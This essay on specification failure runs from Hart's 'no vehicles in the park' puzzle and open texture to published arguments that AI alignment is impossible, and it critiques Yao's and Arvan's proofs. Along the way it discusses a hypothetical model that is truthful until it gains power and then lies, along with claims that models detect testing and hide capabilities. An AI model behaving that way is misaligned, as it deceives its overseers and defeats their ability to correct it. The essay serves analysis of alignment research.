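# All possible worlds versus reachable worlds: when impossibility results about specification matter in practice

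## What it means for a specification to fail in a possible world

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. People cannot give a machine their wishes directly, so they put them into a form it can use, such as a set of rules, a reward function (a formula that scores the system's behaviour, so that training can increase the score), or a written constitution (a document of principles that a developer trains a model to follow). A *specification* is any such statement of what a system should do or aim at, whether people write it explicitly or the system learns it from examples or people's ratings.

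A specification can work for years and then produce an absurd result when something unexpected happens, and anyone can invent such a case for almost any specification. Several authors argue that because every specification fails in some conceivable world, alignment is impossible. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "fails" and "some conceivable world" mean, and legal philosophers were already debating a version of this question in the 1950s.

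### The sign at the park gate

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) wrote that the rule plainly forbids an ordinary car, but asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with the case of some patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In *No Vehicles in the Park*, Schlag (1999) lists an ambulance, a pram and a wheelchair among the cases later writers added.

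Suppose a keeper at the gate follows the sign to the letter, and the town council that put it up wanted quiet and safe paths. The sign is the specification. The *intent* is what the people who gave the specification wanted, including in cases they did not foresee. A *world* (the technical papers call it an "environment") is one complete way the keeper's circumstances could be, including how they would respond to his actions. Two worlds can therefore differ even if the keeper sees the same ambulance in both when he decides. In one, he turns the ambulance back, the driver finds an unguarded gate fifty metres on, and the patient waits a few seconds longer. In the other, he turns it back, there is no second gate, and the patient dies.

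A *failure world* is a world in which following the specification departs from the intent. The ambulance is the clearest case, since nobody doubts that it is a vehicle and no sane council wanted to keep it out. The pram is less clear because whether a keeper turns parents away depends on whether he counts anything on wheels that carries a person as a vehicle or uses a narrower definition. Schauer (2008) points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that some people would deny that a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. The truck is a good counterexample only because it does count as a vehicle in ordinary English and keeping it out looks silly. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have seen a problem, because poppies are not vehicles.

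Real statutes produce such cases too. New York's statute of wills, as worded in 1889, entitled Elmer Palmer to inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. Schauer notes that the majority and the dissent in his case agreed about what the words required but disagreed about what a court should do about it.

Whether excluding the truck counts as a failure depends on what the council wanted. If it wanted quiet, a truck on a pedestal does no harm, and keeping it out departs from the intent. But keeping it out would be exactly what the council intended if the aim was an unbroken view of grass and trees. So anyone who claims that a specification fails in some world needs a standard of intent to judge by, as well as a description of the world and the rule.

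That standard does not cover every case. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart returned to the park example and considered an electrically propelled toy car. The people who made the rule had decided that quiet mattered more than motorists' convenience. They had not decided whether it mattered more than children's pleasure, because the question had never come up. They have no intent about toy cars until the first child drives up in one and they have to choose. This should not count as a failure of the sign, because nobody had made a decision that its wording could have expressed.

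### Open texture, and the core that survives it

Better drafting helps with prams, but Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher close to Wittgenstein, argued in 1945 that it could not deal with every case, because of what he called *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies. Waismann's examples were a cat that grows to a gigantic size or revives from death, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation. It is unclear whether these would still be a cat and gold, because people gave the words only the distinctions they needed, such as gold from other metals and alloys, and never considered others. Waismann granted that such things do not happen, but said they might, which was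 enough for his purposes.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can remove the vagueness by agreeing that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, nobody knows in advance what doubts will arise, so nobody knows where to draw a line. Some cases are real. Shapiro and Roberts repeat an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. "Mother" was unambiguous while the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child, but reproductive medicine made it possible for them to be two different women.

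Philosophers have disputed how far this goes. One objection is that scientific words such as "gold" refer to whatever structure the stuff really has (its atomic number, as it turned out), so future science will settle the strange cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they observe that such words work only in worlds sufficiently like ours, and that physicists and biologists do not try to cover every world a philosopher can describe. Ben-Yami, who traces the idea back to Wittgenstein, objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. That distinction matters in the park example, because better evidence would help a keeper who cannot tell whether the thing under the tarpaulin is a car, but not one who can see the thing clearly and has no rule for it.

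Hart took the idea from Waismann and drew a much less gloomy lesson from it. He held that general words have a *core* of settled meaning, where nobody doubts that they apply, surrounded by a *penumbra* of debatable cases. The car is in the core and the roller skates are in the penumbra. He called laws "incurably incomplete", but he also insisted that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines", since people could not use general words to communicate without plain cases.

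Schauer was arguing against the American legal realists, who had studied hard appeal cases and concluded that rules decide very little. He adds that one realist, Karl Llewellyn, recognized that such cases were unrepresentative. Llewellyn compared the relation of litigated cases to the whole pool of disputes with that of homicidal mania or sleeping sickness to normal life. A list of failure worlds that philosophers have thought up is unrepresentative in much the same way, because they went looking for failures. The list shows that the penumbra exists but gives almost no information about how wide it is.

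The range of cases a rule leaves unsettled varies with the subject. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart argued that rules leave cases unsettled because the people who make them don't know future facts and haven't fully decided what they are aiming for. If the world had only a finite number of features, and people knew all of them and every way they could combine, they could provide for each possibility in advance, but our world is not like that. A flat rule against killing still works well, with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence, because very few accompanying facts change anybody's mind about it. Many more facts affect what counts as "reasonable care", so the law leaves much more of that to be decided case by case.

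The division between core and penumbra is less clear than this suggests. The ambulance falls within the core of "vehicle", but keeping it out of the park is still wrong, so clear wording doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Hart conceded late in life that a legal system could define the core by a rule's purpose instead of its wording. In *Another Ride on Vehicles in the Park*, Tamanaha goes further and agrees with Fuller that purpose already affects what readers take the plain meaning of the park rule to be. If that is right, a human keeper who follows the sign "to the letter" is slightly unrealistic.

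Hart described a judge who refuses to leave the borderline open in a rule banning vehicles from a park. He defines a vehicle as anything that people normally use on land, that can carry a person and that can propel itself. This settles cases in advance, but it also bans a child's electric car and allows bicycles and aeroplanes, whatever the council would have thought of them. Software is often in this judge's position. A program that has to return yes or no, or a reward function that has to return a number, returns one for a pram, a truck and things nobody has yet imagined. Where the open texture of the original words would have made a human judge stop to think, the software gives an answer that may be wrong. Making a specification complete, so that it always yields a verdict, does not by itself make the verdicts match the intent.

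In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) tries to prove mathematically that nobody can completely specify "harm" for a machine if the true standard of harm lies outside the specification. The proof compares two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about whether a case is truly harmful before anyone consults the specification, and *mutual information* is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that the mutual information is always less than the entropy. According to the proof sketch, the true standard contains information that the specification lacks because the standard is external, whereas a perfect specification would lack none.

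But the first step assumes what it has to prove. A photocopy is separate from the original and can still contain every word of it. If only ten sorts of thing ever came to the park gate, and the council's wishes depended on nothing else, a list of ten verdicts would capture those wishes completely, even though they were in the councillors' heads. To rule this out, Young would need Hart's point that our world is not so simple, and the argument would then depend on open texture. Besides, mutual information is an average over cases, and strictly speaking a specification falls short whether it errs on one case in a million or on half of them.

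Young also proposes to estimate the entropy from how much people disagree when they label cases. The example is medical triage, where people may disagree about whether a doctor should treat five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient. As with Hart's toy car, if people disagree about what counts as harm, there may be no single standard that the specification fails to meet.

### "For every" and "there exists"

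Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there exists". Let *s* be a specification, *w* a world and *W* the set of worlds under discussion, and keep the intent fixed. Write Fail(*s*, *w*) for "following *s* in *w* departs from the intent". Then a perfect sign is one for which

∀*w* ∈ *W*: not Fail(*s*, *w*),

and a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a sign is perfect:

∃*w* ∈ *W*: Fail(*s*, *w*).

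The pessimist about specifications makes a larger claim, about all signs at once:

∀*s* ∃*w* ∈ *W*: Fail(*s*, *w*).

In this last line, the failure world may be different for each sign. If the council adds "except ambulances" to the sign, the patient gets help, but now there is a world in which an ambulance driver uses the park as a short cut home. Swapping the two symbols gives ∃*w* ∀*s*, which means that there is one world in which every possible sign fails. That claim is far stronger, and it is false for the park. For any one world in which the council has a wish, somebody who knows about that world can write a sign that gets it right. The pessimist's claim also depends on which worlds belong in *W*, and a world that somebody can describe need not be one that the keeper could ever face.

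### Three sorts of guarantee

The existence of a failure world doesn't establish how likely or how bad that world is. Suppose that exactly one of four things happens at the gate on any given day. The numbers are illustrative, and each row groups many worlds that differ only in details.

| What arrives | Probability | Loss if the keeper follows the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Only cars and motorcycles | 0.95 | 0 |
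| A pram | 0.04 | 1 |
| The truck for the war memorial | 0.009 | 20 |
| An ambulance on its way to a patient | 0.001 | 1,000 |

A *worst-case guarantee* is a promise that holds in every world of a stated set, however unlikely each world is. The best one available here is that the loss never exceeds 1,000. That bound would stay the same if the ambulance came only once in a million years, but adding a row with a larger loss to the table would raise it, even if that row had probability zero.

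An *average-case guarantee* limits the expected loss, which is the sum of each loss times its probability. Here that is 0 + 0.04 + 0.18 + 1 = 1.22. The ambulance accounts for 1 of that 1.22, although it comes on one day in a thousand.

A *high-probability guarantee* limits the loss on all but a small share of days and sets no limit on the rest. With probability 99% the loss is at most 1, and with probability 99.9% it is at most 20. If the loss from the ambulance rose to a million, the average would rise from 1.22 to 1,000.22, but neither guarantee would change.

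A single world where the sign fails, if its probability and loss are unknown, refutes only the promise that the sign never fails anywhere in the set. Refuting a promise about the average, or about 99% of cases, requires those numbers.

The probabilities can themselves be wrong, or change, and researchers often measure how far one probability distribution lies from another with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes *x*, of P(*x*) × ln(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)). If P describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q a fair coin, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (about 0.53 bits with logarithms to base 2). Each flip of the biased coin therefore adds on average 0.37 nats of evidence that it is not the fair one, and after ten flips the odds have typically shifted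 by a factor of about 40. The divergence depends on direction, and from the fair coin to the biased one it is about 0.51 nats. If P sometimes produces an outcome to which Q gives no chance, the divergence is infinite. A small divergence can still go with a large change in losses. If the ambulance comes on one day in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, with correspondingly fewer ordinary days, the new distribution lies only about 0.014 nats from the old one, but the average loss at the gate rises from 1.22 to 10.22.

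## The argument from failure in some world to the impossibility of alignment

If the sign at the park gate fails on one day, that disproves the claim that it works every day, but nobody would conclude that the council should give up on signs. Several writers on AI draw a similarly sweeping conclusion. They argue that alignment is impossible because, whatever goal people give a system and however long they test it, there remains a case in which it goes wrong.

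### Two rules that fit the same evidence

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, the University of Tampa philosopher Marcus Arvan compares two rules that a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Every answer the model gives before that date fits both rules, so no test before then can show which one it has learned. The date has passed, but any later date gives the same problem.

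Arvan thinks the problem is general because people can type anything they like into a model and put it in endlessly many situations, while researchers only ever see a few of them. No model has had power over humanity, for instance, so researchers can only simulate that case and hope the result carries over. He doesn't think that looking inside the model helps, since that evidence also comes from a small sample of situations. Nor does it help to give the model a better goal, such as doing what human beings prefer, because it may have learned a distorted version of the goal that nobody will notice until it acts on it. (He calls the number of possible prompts uncountable. It is not, and a model that reads only a limited length of text can receive only finitely many, but one untested case is enough for his purposes.)

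The puzzle is older than AI. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if people examine them before some date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why people expect the next one to be green. Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, raised a similar doubt about arithmetic. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 might have been following a rule that gives the ordinary sum for those and 5 for everything else.

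Arvan is right about a good deal here. Write D for everything the model has done so far, A for the plain rule and B for the rule with the date in it. Both rules predict D perfectly, so by Bayes' theorem

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B).

The tests don't change the odds between A and B, and a million more tests before the date wouldn't either.

In the longer version of the argument, in *AI & Society*, he goes further and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because for every aligned rule that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned rules with a time limit fit it too. This doesn't follow, because a count of rules is not a probability. Counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance. But the rules in an endless list ("lie from day 1", "lie from day 2" and so on) can't all have the same chance, because their chances would add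 up to zero or infinity instead of one.

Suppose instead that someone initially gives the plain rule a probability of 1/2, "lie from day 1" a probability of 1/4, "lie from day 2" 1/8, and so on, halving each time. Ten truthful days eliminate the first ten lying rules. Infinitely many remain, but their initial probabilities add up to only 1/2048, so the plain rule now has a probability of about 99.9%.

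Those starting probabilities are invented, and someone else could choose worse ones. If the plain rule and "tell the truth until you have power, then lie" each start at 1/2, the odds stay even as long as the model has no power, however well it behaves. So the disagreement is about which starting probabilities are reasonable for a trained model, and settling it requires knowing something about how training works.

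A question on the forum LessWrong, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, uses gravity as an example. Gravity has worked every year so far, which is also what we would see if it were going to stop in 2030, and people sensibly prefer the simpler theory. But the questioner doubts that the same preference is safe for language models, because their learning algorithms can have complicated consequences that nobody intended. Arvan gives similar reasons, writing that models detect when researchers are testing them, hide what they can do, and keep doing both after safety training. If this is true of a given model, it is a good reason to take the dated rule seriously, and just as good a reason with two candidate rules as with infinitely many.

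### Bridges, chips and people

A bridge's fifty-year record of carrying lorries fits both the theory that it is sound and the theory that it is sound only until next New Year's Eve. Engineers ignore the second theory because they also know how steel rusts and fatigues, and nothing they know suggests that it would fail because of the date.

Jasper Yao, another pessimist, denies that this comparison helps AI. He writes in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) that engineers must list every credible way a bridge or a reactor can fail before they build it, and that nobody can make such a list for an AI system in an open world. But because the list only has to cover credible failures, engineers can leave out the New Year's Eve bridge, along with infinitely many other conceivable failures, and still count it as complete. It may well be true that nobody can yet say which failures of a large language model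 are credible, but that is because people understand these models poorly, which could change.

One reply in the LessWrong thread answers Arvan with the example of a computer chip. In 1994, a flaw in how the Pentium processor divided numbers led to a recall that cost Intel $475 million. No one can test a divider on every pair of numbers. Even two 32-bit inputs make about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second. By Arvan's reasoning, then, nobody could ever trust a divider. Intel turned to *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a design gives the right result for every input, including untested ones. The commenter writes that Intel has avoided another major recall over a design error in the thirty years since.

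The comparison is limited because everyone agrees on what division is, whereas the council in Hart's example had no view about toy cars until one turned up. The commenter also admits that better methods than testing take a long time to develop. Programmers recognised in the 1970s that they needed a better way to prevent errors in how programs use memory, but the programming language Rust, which provides one, became a realistic choice for most projects only in the last decade or so. Still, the chip example shows that a question no amount of testing can settle can sometimes be settled another way.

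The puzzle also applies to people, who were the subject of Kripke's version. An honest colleague's record also fits the theory that he will start stealing next March. Arvan accepts the parallel and writes in Scientific American that "adequately aligned" behaviour is possible only in the way we get it from human beings, through police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and realign those who misbehave.

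This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because the record of police forces is finite too. Deterrence has worked tolerably well up to now, but that is also consistent with the theory that it will stop working in 2030. If Arvan may rely on the record of institutions despite this, engineers may also rely on the record of their methods. His remedy also has a timing problem, because the model in his example starts to lie when it gains power over humanity, and by then the police can't do much about it. The remedy works only if somebody catches the misbehaviour while there is still time to respond.

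Other philosophers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same puzzle. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, start from the fact that people do manage to follow rules in the same way as one another. They argue that developers can use Wittgenstein's observations about how people do this to decide what to control when they assemble large training data sets.

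### Safe on every possible input

Yao's June 2025 preprint explicitly assumes a worst-case standard, under which an agent counts as safe only if someone has proved that it will not cause catastrophic harm on any possible input.

Before presenting any theorems, Yao describes what he calls the Enumeration Paradox. He argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but to make the result safe they would need examples covering every rule, which they cannot produce without the list. However, learning from examples is useful because the examples don't have to cover everything. Nobody can list the rules for recognising a handwritten 7, yet programs learn to read postcodes with some errors. The paradox depends on requiring no errors at all.

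The theorem on finite audits is correct and easy to prove. For any finite set of tests, there is a policy (a rule that gives an output for each input) that passes all of them and is catastrophically unsafe on some input outside the set. We can build one by taking a policy that passes every test and changing its output on one untested input to a catastrophic one. The quantifiers are in the same order as in the pessimist's claim about signs: for every test suite there is a bad policy, and a different suite may need a different one. A developer cannot learn from the theorem whether the policy they actually have is one of the bad ones.

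It also matters that the bad policy's builder knows the tests. If the tester instead draws inputs at random after the policy is fixed, a policy that fails on a share *p* of inputs passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A policy that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests. One that fails on one input in a million has a 99.9% chance, so we learn almost nothing about failures that rare from a thousand tests. And if the policy fails only after some future date or once it gains power, no number of tests drawn from the present will include an input on which it fails.

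In *No Certificate for Alignment*, also a preprint, Agarwal (2026) is more careful about what such results establish. She considers a checker that passes or rejects AI systems, and asks that it never pass a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and run in a reasonable time. She concludes that no checker can meet all three requirements when alignment means correct behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs, although a checker can meet any two.

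Her example is a system with one adjustable number θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 whenever its input is greater than θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A checker that tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets a 1 every time, whether θ is 0.04 or 0.06. If the checker must never pass a misaligned system, it has to reject both systems. The system with θ = 0.04 is still aligned, and the checker rejects it because these inputs can't distinguish it from the system with θ = 0.06.

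Agarwal's proof also leaves aside checkers that can read θ directly. In this toy case, such a checker needs only to compare θ with 0.05. Working out the behaviour of a large neural network from its billions of parameters is much harder, but a limit on what testers can learn by submitting inputs does not necessarily limit what they can learn by examining the system.

### Two of Yao's theorems that do not hold up

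Yao also claims that there is no universal alignment technique. The precise claim is that for any list of techniques A₁, A₂, A₃, …, each of which takes a policy and returns a modified one, some policy defeats every technique on the list. The proof uses *diagonalisation*, which builds an object that disagrees with each item on a list in turn. Yao applies each technique Aᵢ to a policy known to be safe, then defines a new policy π* that does the opposite of what the modified policy does on any input labelled *i*.

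This makes π* differ from the policy Aᵢ produces when applied to the *safe* policy, but the theorem needs π* to remain unsafe after Aᵢ modifies it. A technique that replaces every policy with one that always gives a harmless default answer would make π* safe on every input. So the theorem as Yao states it is false, and the safe policy that refutes it is the kind his own proof assumes. The technique is useless because it also discards everything the original policy could do. A theorem about techniques that keep a system useful might be true and would be more interesting, but this proof doesn't establish it.

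Yao's most striking claim is that safe policies have *measure zero*. Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line across a page has zero area, so a dart that lands on the page at random has no chance of hitting it, and Yao claims that safe settings of a neural network's parameters are like that line. He argues that a small change to the parameters can always turn a safe network into an unsafe one. The safe set then has an *empty interior*, meaning that it contains no solid ball, however small. From this he infers that it has no volume.

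The inference is wrong because a set with empty interior can still have positive measure. There is a fraction between any two numbers, so the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no interval, and their interior is empty. But the fractions have total length zero, so the irrationals have length 1. The longer proof in Yao's appendix makes the same mistake less obviously. It assumes that the safe set fills nearly all of every small enough ball around some point, then finds an unsafe point in each ball and treats this as a contradiction, but a set can fill nearly all of a ball without containing every point in it.

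The earlier step fails too. Yao defines a safety margin, calls a network safe if its margin is at least ε, and states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. Suppose one network has a margin of 2ε. By continuity, every network close enough to it has a margin above ε, so it is surrounded by a ball of safe networks with positive volume. On Yao's premises, then, a single network with a margin above ε refutes the theorem. In Agarwal's toy family, for example, the aligned systems take up 5% of the range of θ.

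Yao reports a simulation in support of the measure-zero claim. He drew 50,000 simple linear policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing a hazard, which was his threshold. If policies under that threshold had measure zero, the expected number would have been zero. The simulation doesn't strictly test the theorem, because ε is a distance between inputs in the theorem and a share of bad outcomes in the simulation. But it hardly supports his conclusion that finding a safe policy would take a computer larger than the known universe, since finding one in the simulation took about 270 random draws on average.

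Developers don't search for policies by drawing them at random. In another theorem, Yao counts all the functions that answer yes or no to a ten-bit input, assumes that only one is safe, and calculates that the safe fraction is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. By the same reasoning, nobody could build an adding machine, since only one of all the functions of two numbers gives their sum.

Yao's result about checking is better, but it covers less than he says. He proves that verifying safety is *coNP-complete*, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The proof applies to error rates below 2⁻ᵐ for inputs of *m* bits, but Yao applies it to a required error rate of one in a billion. 2⁻ᵐ is already smaller than that when *m* is 30, and a language model's inputs are far longer than 30 bits. For language models, then, the proof covers only error rates much stricter than one in a billion.

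### Why study the worst case at all

It is still reasonable to study the worst case. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people who work on cryptography, computational complexity and risk management also concentrate on the worst case, because it shows the least they would need to deal with a problem fully. He therefore considers the hardest version he can think of, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Anyone who could control that could also control simpler systems.

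A solution to the hardest case would also apply to easier ones, which is a good reason to look for one. But an impossibility result for the hardest system doesn't show that anyone will fail to control an easier one. Yampolskiy knows this. He gives a program that plays noughts and crosses as an example of a fully controllable system, and he leaves average cases to future work. He connects the hardest case to the rest by forecasting that technology will eventually force people to face it, and that they will get only one chance.

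He also writes that where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Survival itself is all or nothing, but its probability can be anything between 0 and 1, and a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is much safer than one with a one-in-ten chance. Someone may reasonably refuse both, but that is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and it doesn't follow from a theorem about the worst case.

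*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) is more restrained than some of the arguments that cite results of this kind. The survey collects some forty results and sorts them by mechanism. The groups cover the limits of deduction (such as Gödel's and Turing's theorems), the limits of induction (such as the no-free-lunch theorems and Goodman's riddle), systems that no amount of data can tell apart, trade-offs between things people want, and problems that take too long to compute. The survey also marks whether anyone has proved each result. It lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved, though not rigorously and only under degenerate conditions, and the claim that AI is unexplainable as unproved. It finds that some of the theorems are too specific to apply widely or rest on hidden assumptions. It concludes that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, but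 a system could still be secure without such a guarantee.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, describes another argument that moves from failure in some world to impossibility. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that for any review process there will be programs that fool it, and that AI safety is therefore impossible for superintelligent systems.

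Pessimists don't have to infer that alignment is impossible from its failure in some possible world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, writes in *AGI Ruin* that no part of his case claims that anything is impossible in principle. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future with simple ideas that work, and complains that people don't have it. All he asks of alignment is a significant chance that anyone survives, so his argument doesn't depend on whether perfect alignment can be proved impossible.

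### The premises that are missing

Put as briefly as possible, the argument runs: every specification fails in some possible world, so alignment is impossible. The premise is about what could happen, and the conclusion is about what people can achieve. The park sign satisfies the premise, and the park may still be perfectly pleasant for a hundred years. To get to a conclusion that matters in practice, a pessimist needs something like this, for a stated class *C* of specifications:

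1. Every specification in *C* has a failure world.
2. The system will reach such a world, either by chance or because something steers it there.
3. The loss in that world is unacceptable.
4. Nobody can correct the failure in time to prevent that loss.

It follows that no specification in *C* is acceptable. The argument is valid only if one and the same world satisfies all the conditions. In the notation of the park example, the claim is

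∀*s* ∈ *C* ∃*w*: Fail(*s*, *w*) and Reached(*s*, *w*) and Unacceptable(*s*, *w*) and not Corrected(*s*, *w*).

Prams reach the gate every month, but turning one away does little harm, and the council can change the sign within days. Turning away an ambulance could kill someone, but an ambulance may never come. We can't combine the frequency of the first case with the severity of the second to show that the sign will lead to terrible failures.

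"Will reach" is also stronger than it needs to be. Most people would reject a system with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and the worse the loss, the smaller the chance they would accept. At the other extreme, Seth Herd grants in the LessWrong thread that *permanent* alignment is impossible, as anything permanent probably is, but adds that the failure could take much longer than the heat death of the universe. A failure world that distant would satisfy the first premise but have no practical importance.

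The pessimists also make claims that bear on the other premises. Yao argues that highly capable systems search out edge cases and so turn every deployment into a worst case. Arvan expects a misaligned model to hide its aims just long enough to cause harm, and Yampolskiy expects us to get only one attempt at the hardest problem. These claims may be true, and the conclusion depends on them far more than on the theorems. But they are predictions about how particular systems will behave and how quickly people will notice, and the proofs don't make them more likely.

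Even if all four premises are true, they rule out only the specifications in *C*. If *C* is the class of fixed signs that a keeper follows to the letter, the council can still hire a keeper who calls the town hall when something odd arrives. Yao also allows for approaches that don't check behaviour against a specification fixed in advance.

A pessimist can try to widen the class until it includes everything. Suppose the sign reads "do whatever the council would want". This wording has no failure world, because we judge failure by what the council would want. The keeper may still misunderstand it, which is Arvan's point about goals such as doing what human beings prefer. The pessimist can therefore let *C* include every rule that a model could learn from its training. But *C* then contains "tell humans the truth", Arvan's own example of good behaviour, and he gives no world in which it fails.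 He argues that people cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether it has learned that rule or the one with the date in it, but the model may still have learned the good one.

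## What "all" ranges over in the main theorems

Whether the claim that "every specification fails somewhere" is worrying depends on which specifications and worlds it covers. The same is true of the theorems people cite to support it. One covers every way of labelling a set of data, another every explanation of a person's behaviour, and another every policy an agent could follow. An assumption that avoids one of these results may not avoid the others.

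### Three signs and three days

Suppose the council has drafted three signs, and one of three vehicles comes to the gate each day.

| Sign | Ambulance on a call, siren on | Ambulance driver taking a short cut home, siren off | Joyrider in a car with a siren on the roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No vehicles" | fails | works | works |
| "No vehicles except ambulances" | works | fails | works |
| "No vehicles except those sounding a siren" | works | works | fails |

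Each of the three signs fails on one kind of day, but on any kind of day two of them work. In the notation of the park example, ∀*s* ∃*w*: Fail(*s*, *w*) is true of this table, and ∃*w* ∀*s*: Fail(*s*, *w*) is false.

The practical difference is whether it would help the council to know which vehicle is coming. If it has to put up a sign before it knows, it can't be sure of choosing well, but if somebody tells it first, it can put up a sign that works. Knowing the vehicle wouldn't help on a day when all three signs failed.

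Without a call, the council has to consider how common each vehicle is. If the three are equally common, each sign fails on a third of days, so none is better than the others. If joyriders are rare, the siren sign is clearly the best.

A fourth sign, "No vehicles except ambulances sounding a siren", works on all three days, so the table proves a result only about the three signs it lists. A pessimist could then add a column for an ambulance with a broken siren, where the fourth sign fails, and the council could answer with a fifth sign. They could continue this way for a long time without learning whether any of the new vehicles will ever turn up.

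### Every way of labelling the data

The *no-free-lunch theorems* are about learning from examples, and people often cite them to show that no general-purpose learning method can exist. David Wolpert published a well-known version in 1996.

Suppose eight kinds of things come to the gate, and the council wants the keeper to admit some (label 1) and refuse the others (label 0). There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight. A program learns the council's verdicts on five of them and has to predict the other three. The five verdicts leave 2³ = 8 possible labellings. The table shows how many of the three verdicts each of two programs predicts correctly.

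| True labels of the three unseen things | Program that predicts 1, 1, 1 | Program that predicts 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each program gets half of its 24 predictions right. Any other program would do the same, because each unseen thing has the label 1 in four of the completions and 0 in the other four. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states the theorem for any number of labels. With *k* labels, the average error on unseen inputs is (*k* − 1)/*k* for every learning method, so a program that reads the ten handwritten digits would be wrong 90% of the time.

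Programs that read postcodes do far better than that. The theorem gives every completion the same weight, which amounts to assuming a world without patterns, so no learner can use the five known verdicts to predict the other three. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under the same assumption, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

Different weights give a different result. Suppose the five known verdicts are all 1, and someone gives the completion 1, 1, 1 a weight of one half and divides the rest equally among the other seven completions. The program that predicts 1, 1, 1 has an expected accuracy of about 71%, and the one that predicts 0, 0, 0 has about 29%.

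Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, contrast Wolpert's theorem with one by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that involves no averaging over problems. It guarantees that for every learning method there is a problem on which that method will probably do badly while some other method does perfectly. For the program that predicts 1, 1, 1, the hard problem in the table is 0, 0, 0, which a program that refuses everything unfamiliar would get entirely right. Because the theorem makes no assumption about how likely the problems are, it holds however they are weighted, but it can't be used to work out how often a learner will meet its hard problem.

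### Data with patterns in it

The usual reply to Wolpert's theorem is that real data have structure, an idea that Kolmogorov complexity makes precise. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints it. A very short program can print a million 1s in a row, but printing a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly take a program about a million bits long.

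Nearly all strings, like the coin tosses, can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of *n* − *k* bits or less, so the fraction of strings that can be shortened by at least *k* bits is less than 2¹⁻ᵏ. For a saving of 21 bits, that is less than one string in a million. A list of labels is also a string, so anyone who gives all labellings equal weight is assuming that the labels are almost certainly noise.

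Lattimore and Hutter instead use a weighting in which each program of length ℓ adds 2^(−ℓ) to the weight of whatever it prints, so simple labellings get more weight. They prove that when there are two labels, and all but a fixed number of inputs in a sufficiently large set are already labelled, some learning method has an average error below one half. The gain comes from the labelling that assigns 1 to every input. It keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are, so a method that continues an unbroken run of 1s does better than random guessing. They call the result "unfortunately extremely weak", and an error of 49.999% would satisfy it.

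Goldblum and colleagues have better evidence that structure helps in practice. They trained neural networks to predict the labels in several real data sets, including two standard collections of pictures, and then used the networks to compress the labels. Even counting the size of the network, most of the compressed files were much smaller than they could have been if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as pictures, and networks designed for recognising images still learned to make good predictions from them. So one kind of learner can handle quite different problems, which would be very surprising if real problems were a random sample of all possible ones.

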